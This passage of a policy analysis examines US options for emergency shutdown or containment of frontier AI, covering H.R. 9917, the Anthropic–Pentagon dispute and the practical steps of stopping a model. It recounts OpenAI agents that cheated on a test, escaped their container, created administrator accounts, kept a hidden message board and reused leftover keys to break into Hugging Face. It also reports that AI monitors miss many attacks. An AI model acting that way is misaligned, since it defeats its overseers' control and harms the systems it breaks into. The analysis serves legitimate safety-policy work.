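Once the secretary decides that an incident has occurred, the response must be proportionate to how serious and immediate it is. It could be as small as suspending one account. In writing the rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and intermediate steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version. This improves on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no intermediate option it could carry out in time.

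A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify this, by inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

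These provisions put speed first, which seems right for an order that might have to work within hours. But they leave most of the argument for later, so a mistaken shutdown could last for weeks. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

The maximum fine is $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. Homeland Security could impose either fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so fines would not force a company to obey immediately. If time were short, the secretary could ask the attorney general to seek a court order, even before a violation occurred.

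### Would it have covered the escape in July?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Lieu has cited unauthorized hacks by AI models as the reason to pass it quickly. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill as written might not have applied to that breach. The breach began inside a structured test, and the bill doesn't cover incidents that occur during structured testing.

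A government lawyer could answer that OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of tasks that did not include Hugging Face's servers, and that once the agents left the controlled environment, they were arguably no longer in a test. This reading fits the bill's purpose, but the bill does not define "structured testing," and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the whole episode was one evaluation that went wrong. Nobody would want to argue over this while the intrusion was still under way.

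The revenue threshold is another problem. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models in the July incident. Even released models might not be covered at first, because the $500 million must have come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, Fable 5 was not covered in June 2026, since it had earned nothing in 2025. If it means large AI systems in general, the major developers would easily qualify through their older models. The second reading seems more sensible, but the bill should specify it.

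Homeland Security could fix some of this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of the companies and technology covered. But the department could not change the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing. Congress could fix that with a short amendment that lifts the exclusion when a system acts outside its test environment.

Under the bill, the secretary also can't give an order until an incident "has occurred". This matters less for loss of control than for misuse, because a model pursuing an unintended goal counts as an incident even if it has harmed nobody. If OpenAI's agents had been working for a customer, their message board might have been enough to allow an order in May. The requirement could cause a long delay when people misuse a model. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be doing what its user asked, without hiding anything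 or resisting a shutdown. Depending on how officials read "unintended", they might have to wait for ten deaths before the secretary could act.

For the same reason, the bill would probably not have authorized the June order, which responded to a bypass that someone might use later. Lieu and Moran cited the June case when they announced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, but the bill would not stop Commerce from sending another export letter.

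Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That deadline would have given OpenAI until early August to report the July incident, more than three weeks after its agents' last action inside Hugging Face. A commander would need to know much sooner, perhaps through the task force's reporting system, for the shutdown power to be useful.

The table sets the orders a commander might want against current law and the bill. The entries are judgments about untested law.

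| Order | Best power today | Under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop offering a model to the public | Export letter, if remote use counts as an export | Yes, after a covered incident |
| Stop a test inside the company | No clear power | Probably not |
| Suspend one dangerous account | Sanctions, if the user is foreign | Yes, after a covered incident |
| Hand over activity records | Defense Production Act, probably slowly | Yes, by subpoena |
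| Put defenders first in line for computing power | Defense Production Act | No change |
| Stop federal agencies from using a model | CISA directive or presidential order | No change |

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who but less clear about when, which officials would argue about most during an emergency.

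### Will Congress pass it?

Lieu wanted the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills die. He gained some influence on November 18, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

In the Senate, a separate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require companies to have a kill switch. Kennedy tried to pass it on September 16 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul thought it "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day without hearing from the people in it. Kennedy said Senate Republicans didn't want to do anything.

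A broader Senate draft would give the government power to block unsafe models, which might allow it to act before an incident. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also create a legal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws could reduce support for the draft. Lieu accepts federal rules that set a minimum for the states, but has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

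Democrats won both chambers in November, which made a shutdown law more likely in 2027. But Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the law would need either Trump's signature or votes from many of the Republicans who, according to Kennedy, would rather do nothing.

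## Would AI developers accept direction?

Unless Congress passes a shutdown law, a joint command would depend heavily on developers agreeing to its requests. Warp Speed also relied on companies' consent, which it got mostly by paying them. A commander who wanted a company to switch off a product would have to offer something other than money.

### How Warp Speed won over the drug companies

In the spring of 2020, a company with a promising COVID-19 vaccine could easily have lost money on it. The vaccine might fail after the company had paid for large trials and new factories, or it might work but arrive after the epidemic had faded. Researchers had shelved their vaccines against SARS, a related virus, in the 2000s because that epidemic had faded. The government took on most of this risk for five of the six companies by agreeing to buy their doses even if the FDA rejected the vaccines.

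The government also addressed vaccine makers' fear of lawsuits. In March 2020 the health secretary used the PREP Act, a 2005 law, to protect them from nearly all injury claims, except in cases of willful misconduct. People with serious injuries could apply to a federal compensation fund instead.

Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed money for development. The government promised it up to $483 million in April and up to $472 million more in July, when its large trial was about to start. In August it ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed. In July the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer got a higher price for taking on the development risk itself, $19.50 a dose compared with about $15 for Moderna. Pfizer's chief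 executive, Albert Bourla, told CBS that September that he had wanted to spare its scientists the bureaucracy that comes with government money.

Pfizer was happy to sell to the government but didn't want to be supervised by it. The leading AI developers are probably more like Pfizer than Moderna, because they can raise the enormous amounts of capital they need without the government. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, about as much as the highest estimate of Warp Speed's whole budget.

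### What a shutdown would cost a developer

A drug company that cooperated with Warp Speed gained a buyer, whereas an AI developer that obeyed a shutdown order would start losing sales within the hour. Many of its customers could switch to a rival's model the same day, and some would never come back. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days while competitors' models stayed on sale.

The prospect of a shutdown also gives companies a reason not to report problems. If a developer reports that its model has done something alarming and the government takes the model offline, the developer loses business to a rival that hid the same problem.

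Some orders would be less expensive. In July, OpenAI lost research time but no customers when it chose to shut down the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies also have their own reasons to withdraw a dangerous product, including avoiding lawsuits. Drug companies usually recall faulty medicines voluntarily, sometimes after the FDA asks. The hard case is a popular model whose danger is disputed, because the company is certain to lose money by withdrawing it and the government can point only to a possible harm.

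### What the companies have agreed to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

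The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text allows for laws or regulations later.

For an emergency commander, the accord's main weakness is that none of its four layers involves a government official. A company could follow it fully and still refuse to switch off a model. It also lacks the signatures of Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out data centers that run other companies' models, and of the Chinese developers of the best open models. The accord would still be useful, because a commander could ask the board committee and the auditor whether the company's account of an incident was true.

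Only about two months after the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models, eight AI companies signed classified-network agreements that the White House publicized. This suggests that the industry as a whole does not strongly object to working with the military. But these companies were gaining a customer, as the vaccine makers did, so the agreements are little evidence of how the companies would react to an order that cost them money.

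The companies have begun to discuss limits on their own progress. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

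Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept getting more powerful.

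This exchange is encouraging because both companies accept, at least in principle, that they might have to hold a model back. But it is only a few days old, and the companies disagree about what to measure. Even if they agreed on a limit, it would mainly help prevent emergencies. It could help during one if the companies also promised to stop any model found to exceed it, because nobody would have to argue about whether the danger was serious enough.

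### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows how much a developer may be willing to lose rather than follow an instruction it thinks is wrong. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

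On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

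The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first, and she set aside one designation. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

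The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. An appeal in the California case was also continuing in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

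The Pentagon's position has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. An emergency commander would have the same concern. If a developer lent its model to hunt for an intruder in hospital networks, the commander would need to know that the company wouldn't withdraw it halfway through.

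But Anthropic was more cooperative than the dispute suggests. By January, its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, both of which a command might want. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In June, Anthropic immediately obeyed the Commerce Department's export order, though it objected that officials had given no clear reason for it (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

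Anthropic refused to let the government use its model with fewer limits, but stopped offering two models when the government told it to in June. An emergency shutdown order would be more like the June order, so the Pentagon dispute seems fairly weak evidence that developers would resist one. The dispute also involves only one company, whose leaders talk about the dangers of AI more than most. A developer that thinks those dangers are exaggerated might accept the Pentagon's terms but fight a shutdown.

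The dispute probably did more damage to trust. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation, is now building the Super Intelligence Force's system for reporting incidents. Anthropic's lawyers may wonder how he would use a candid report. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade groups also took its side, according to Clearinghouse. Presumably they thought the same thing could happen to other companies.

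The courts might not protect a company in time, either. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. A developer would expect similar treatment in an AI emergency, so it would want assurances beforehand.

### What only the developers know

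A commander could not simply take over if a developer refused. The company's engineers know which machines are running a model, what the model can reach and how to stop it without destroying evidence. Even they can miss things. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of its research models. Federal officials arriving with a court order would take much longer to work all this out, and CAISI has only about 30 people to send.

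The government also knows little about the most powerful models. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

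OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff are debating whether future models should stay inside the companies. If the models do stay internal, the government might learn even less about them, since the June executive order offers it access only in the run-up to a release.

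People who are worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their companies. Still, these employees could be a commander's most important allies. They are likely to see the first signs of trouble, and managers would find it hard to defy a reasonable order if their own engineers thought it was right. The same engineers might resist an order they thought was political, so after its treatment of Anthropic, the government would have to show them evidence of the danger.

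The command would also need to hear directly from AI companies' employees. On the day of the accord, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the first break-ins. A command that heard only from executives would have missed those warnings. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is a useful start because it protects some safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities. The command would still have to publish a phone number for these employees and have someone answer who could understand their reports.

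### Terms that developers might accept

The closest substitute for a vaccine contract would be compensation. The Agriculture Department pays farmers for infected poultry flocks destroyed to stop bird flu, but not for birds that the disease has already killed, so farmers have a financial reason to report outbreaks early. A developer that promptly reported a dangerous model and switched it off could similarly recover part of its lost revenue.

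Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying a company for a danger it created, especially if its lobbyists helped set the price. The Agriculture Department had the same problem with farms that kept getting infected. Since the end of 2024, it has required commercial farms that have had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before it will compensate them for another. The government could likewise pay only AI developers whose outside auditors had approved their controls, and only up to a limit Congress had set beforehand.

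Liability protection would cost the government less. A developer that obeys a shutdown order might cut off a hospital, and the developer's lawyers would worry about lawsuits from patients' families. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from damages when they comply with an order issued under it, but that act is a poor basis for a shutdown. Congress could include a similar protection in a shutdown law.

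Companies might try to extend such a shield to the original accident. The 12 months of regulatory relief that the task force reportedly recommended would already go well beyond protecting companies for obeying orders. A narrower rule would protect a developer from claims over the shutdown but not from claims over what its model did beforehand, and a public fund would compensate people harmed by the shutdown. The PREP Act's exception for willful misconduct would also be worth copying.

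Developers would also accept an order more readily if their rivals faced the same rules. In June only Anthropic's models went offline, although the company said that other public models could find the same flaws. Testing those models against the same standard would have either strengthened the government's case or shown that it had none.

But "equal treatment" can become an excuse for inaction if each company insists on waiting until everyone else has stopped. Large developers may also push for standards that smaller ones can't afford to meet. The six signatories already plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for the industry. Every developer should face the same test, but the commander should be able to act against each model as soon as it fails. A regulator outside the command, perhaps a larger CAISI, would write the test after hearing from large and small developers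 and likely victims.

In some emergencies, several developers would have to pause work or share information at the same time. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could closely resemble such an agreement. The Defense Production Act's antitrust protection would help. FEMA used it in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Unlike most of the act, this provision has no expiry date.

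An agreement among the leaders could easily turn into a cartel. OpenAI and Anthropic might set a limit just above their own best models, or choose a measure on which a rival did badly. The disagreement over perplexity shows how much the choice of measure could matter. The act provides some protection by requiring the attorney general to find first that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government could add more by allowing joint pauses only for a declared emergency, ending them after a few weeks unless officials renewed them, and publishing the records afterward.

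The most useful arrangement would probably be for each developer and the command to agree on orders in advance. They would settle who could give an order, how engineers would carry it out, which users would keep access, and what evidence they would need to restore the model. Such an agreement would have spared Anthropic and the Commerce Department much of their confusion in June.

The Washington court's ruling makes this harder. The majority held that a supply chain risk exists if someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and that the company's motive doesn't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On that reading, a developer that prepared to switch off the military's models in an emergency might give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. The government would have to promise in writing that following the command's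 orders could never count against a company. Developers would also want protection against the government changing the terms later, since the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up its restrictions only months after signing their 2025 agreement.

The government can let developers write the technical steps in their own orders, since they understand those steps best, while officials decide what triggers an order. If companies helped set the triggers, they might ask for conditions so strict that no emergency would ever meet them. The government could then hold unannounced drills to test whether a developer can do what it has promised. A developer could still refuse to sign, and the commander would then have only export letters and requests to use with that company.

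## Could it deliver a shutdown or containment?

A joint command with a cooperative developer could probably get a model off the public internet within hours. It would have much more trouble containing a model that had spread to other people's machines, and it could not recall one that its developer had published for anyone to download. Even the easiest of these jobs is not simple, because a powerful model runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

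### What stopping a model involves

The table lists the steps roughly in order, though several would overlap. The chips may belong to the developer, a cloud company or a firm that rents out machines.

| Step | Who can do it | What the government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the incident | Developer, victims' security staff | Compare reports from different companies |
| Find where the model runs | Developer, cloud companies, chip owners | Ask every provider at once, search abroad |
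| Halt it | Developer, or the data center's operator | A shutdown order, if the law allows one |
| Cut off users and outside connections | Developer, cloud companies, network operators | A list of users who should keep access |
| Preserve weights and activity records | Developer, cloud companies | Secure storage, a demand for the records |
| Move dependent services to a backup | Customers and their suppliers | Warnings to hospitals and utilities |
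| Check that it has stopped | Developer, chip owners, outside testers | Independent inspection |
| Decide when to restart | Developer, or officials if they ordered the stop | A test set by a separate regulator |

Confirming an incident can use up much of the time available. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's alarm went off at about noon UTC on July 19. About four hours later, agents broke out of their container and took over the host machine, and within another hour one of them had created an administrator account. Responders began removing the agents' accounts and programs in the first hours of July 20. Staff had also missed an earlier chance on June 27, when an alert led them to the test and its improvised message board but they advised that there was no need to stop.

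OpenAI is now building a system to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. This seems wise for internal tests, where a false alarm wastes only some research time, but a false alarm that switched off a public model could do much more harm. AI monitors also miss some attacks. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested a monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks got past it all ten times, and it caught eight every time. Anthropic had specially designed these attacks, so the monitor might do better against ordinary misbehavior.

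Finding every running copy depends largely on good records. The version that OpenAI overlooked until July 29 was probably easy to miss because it had little traffic. A public model could be harder to trace, because cloud companies often serve popular models to their own customers, who may have built products on them.

Halting a model doesn't undo what it has already set up. On July 20, OpenAI's staff had to shut down six programs that agents had started, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Agents also need passwords and other credentials to get into outside services. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks these credentials, and an operator can use it to stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account. It presumably works only on credentials that somebody knows about, and *Pulling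 the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have already obtained some without their operators' knowledge.

Investigators need a dangerous model's weights and activity records to learn what it did and whether related models might do the same, though responders might want to delete the model immediately. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

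The July incident also shows how easily a company can restart too soon. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, two days after discovering that agents had taken over its software store, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off only the first model would not have prevented the second breach.

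OpenAI has since become more careful and now decides separately for each project whether work can resume. In August it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many other projects were to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### A model on its developer's servers

A shutdown or containment is the case a joint command could handle best, mostly because the developer would do nearly all the work. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of the June order. OpenAI needed ten days from the July 19 alarm to shut down the last version of its research models, but it also had to work out what its agents had done. A command could have spent those ten days warning other possible victims and sending someone independent to check that the models were off.

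The developer might refuse or be unable to act. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describe six escalating responses. The developer first monitors the system, then cuts its network connections and credentials, then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator can shut down the facility, network companies can disconnect it, and a utility can cut the power as a last resort.

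In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented space in a data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false activity records. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, so a commander who called only the developer could not stop the agent.

Cutting power to data centers would probably be slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Data centers also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

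The commander would therefore do better to call the data center's operator, who can switch off particular machines without blacking out the neighborhood. A command could collect operators' emergency numbers now. It should also agree with them on how to verify orders, since an attacker or a misbehaving AI system might fake one.

### Copies on unknown machines

If someone steals a model's weights, or a model copies itself to outside computers, its developer can no longer stop it. The developer's staff can explain what the model needs to run, but cloud companies, network operators and intelligence agencies have to find the copies. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a copy could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centers that could have trained it. A frontier model still needs far more computing power than an ordinary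 laptop has, which narrows the search somewhat.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources. Officials could monitor shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories and require chips that report their location. These records would show where a large model could be running, but not whether one was. Researchers have also proposed ways to verify what data centers do. For example, chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors would compare with the operator's account. That could help enforce an agreement on training, but a thief would be running a finished model and would not cooperate with inspectors.

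In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that stop working without a valid license. If investigators knew which machines held a stolen model, officials could withhold those machines' licenses and stop the model remotely. Versions of the technology already exist, according to Scribner, but engineers would have to harden it against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build it into all advanced chips. The many chips already in use that don't require a license would still work.

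Nobody has a good way to stop a hostile AI system that has already spread around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States might try alone and at short notice. The most extreme is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, sending out pulses that damage electronics below. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and data center walls might still protect the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

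Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very difficult, because it has no central switch. More than 1,500 exchange points and several hundred undersea cables connect its networks. The United States might have more success disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But a capable AI system could use those addresses directly, while the people trying to stop it would lose much of their own communication.

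Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools, either to find and delete the hostile system or to use up the computing power it needs. These tools are still speculative, and they might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data center, which would do less damage when responders know where the model is. Still, the findings suggest that the last-resort defense Wasinger and Yang want from the Super Intelligence Force would be very hard to build. If copies of the model had spread widely, a command would mostly have to find and remove them a few at a time.

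### Models that anyone can download

An openly published model is easy to find but nearly impossible to contain, because people can download its weights, alter them and run the result on their own machines with little oversight. A command could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the files, and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would deter casual users but would not stop anyone who already had a copy, which could easily include a person planning an attack.

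Removing an open model could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face relied on one to investigate the July intrusion. If the government had pushed open models off American services the week before, the company might have taken days longer to understand the attack.

For an open model, then, a command would do better to protect the likely targets. It could test what the model can do, warn the organizations most at risk and help them fix the flaws the model is good at finding. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those its agents showed in July. Until then, testers can use the best closed models to learn what is coming. Getting fixes to thousands of hospitals and water companies in that time would also be much closer to what Warp Speed did than an emergency shutdown would be.

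### Where American reach ends

American cloud companies have data centers in many countries and can usually shut down a model running there remotely. If a foreign company owns the data center, a US command would need help from the owner or the local government. Allies would probably want to help, but they might be reluctant to act in the middle of the night on the word of officials they had never met. An agreement made beforehand could name a contact in each country and specify what evidence each would need to see.

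A shutdown or containment would be much harder in China. No American official can order a Chinese developer or data center to do anything, and in a crisis each government might suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow a rival. Cyber Command could try to disable machines in China, but those machines might belong to a hospital whose computers the AI system had taken over. Chinese officials might also treat the operation as an attack.

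Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. A US command could ask American cloud companies to stop serving a dangerous one, but it could not stop people elsewhere from running it. The Chinese government could not recall it either once people around the world had downloaded the weights.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly concludes that no single country could manage a major loss-of-control incident with AI copies spread across other countries without getting their cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Some of the paper's strongest measures depend on international coordination, but it doesn't discuss that coordination and lists the omission as one of its main limitations.

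### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher proposes sorting incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict. The measures also depend on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting control or several systems are unintentionally causing harm through their interactions.

| Class | Scale of response | If a system resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
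|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools to counter it | Automatic cutoffs, isolated test environments, human approval of key actions |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Network disconnections, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
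| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Cutting power and industrial production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A breaker would stop the systems briefly while people find the fault, and then the systems would come back on. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Companies and regulators could install many of these now with little political trouble.

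If the system resisted, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were sure the danger was gone, because hidden copies might otherwise start up again when networks came back. Gruetzemacher would have responders remove the threat before relaxing any restrictions, and bring machines back in a limited "safe mode" while they check them.

This division is useful for planning but would be hard to apply during an emergency. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, apparently without any wider plan to escape human control, but they worked around the company's defenses and got out again after the first repair. A commander would have been wise to assume they were resisting until the evidence showed otherwise, even if that meant keeping restrictions longer than necessary.

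The July incident fits Class 0, since OpenAI could shut down its own models without outside help. A joint command would be most useful in Class 1, when several cloud companies or networks had to act together. Class 2 would do severe damage, and billions of people might lose reliable access to food, water or medical care, so only the president could reasonably decide on it.

Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. This is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both amounts quickly and with poor information. They could reduce the damage the measures would cause by storing food and medicines in advance and making the power supply more resilient. Leaders who knew the public could cope with a shutdown would also be more willing to order one.

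### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down even one model could do serious harm. A hospital might use it to process patient records, a bank to spot fraud, and a security company to find flaws before attackers do. Some organizations may not know they depend on a model, because they buy software from a supplier that uses it.

After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify every direct or indirect connection to the affected models, be ready to block or reroute those connections, and record when access stopped and which substitute they used. Hospitals and utilities could make these preparations before an emergency. They would also need to test the substitute, since a different model may make different mistakes, and have a way to work without any model. If thousands of customers switched on the same evening, a rival developer might not have enough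 chips to serve them.

In June the government let around 100 trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again before everyone else, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). This kind of exemption works if the danger comes from other people misusing the model. If the model itself is misbehaving, a hospital is no safer than anyone else, so it should move to an older model or stop using AI for a while. Responders could then keep the hospital's service running with the dangerous model off.

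Graduated steps can also take too long. If criminals are using a public model to break into computers, a command can reasonably begin by suspending their accounts, then restrict the model's hacking abilities, and switch the model off only if those steps fail. But a model that is copying itself to outside machines could make more copies while officials worked through the same steps. In that case, the command should stop the model first and restore essential services afterward, even at the risk of a damaging false alarm.

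### China's more centralized approach

China already includes AI in its national emergency planning. It has built a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, and its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

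The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies in September 2025. The guidelines set four levels of severity and sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They also recommend automatic monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for emergencies, act quickly during them and assess their own response afterward.

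China could probably order a shutdown faster than the United States. The state owns the main telephone and internet companies, and developers of public AI services already have to register many of their models with regulators. The government has also been willing to use drastic measures, cutting most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots there in July 2009. An American commander would face lawsuits long before a shutdown had lasted that long. Those lawsuits would slow a response, but they would also protect people from a government that claimed an emergency too readily.

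But central control does not make an incident easier to detect. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure for fear of similar treatment. American employees may also have reasons to keep quiet, but they can more easily take a warning to a journalist or another part of the government.

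China is also less prepared than its plans might suggest. Zhang and colleagues find that its AI rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that much of the technical work for larger emergencies has yet to be done. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures that they would take if their models became dangerously capable. Some Western rules are more specific about reporting. California requires developers to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and the European Union's voluntary code gives them two days to report one that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

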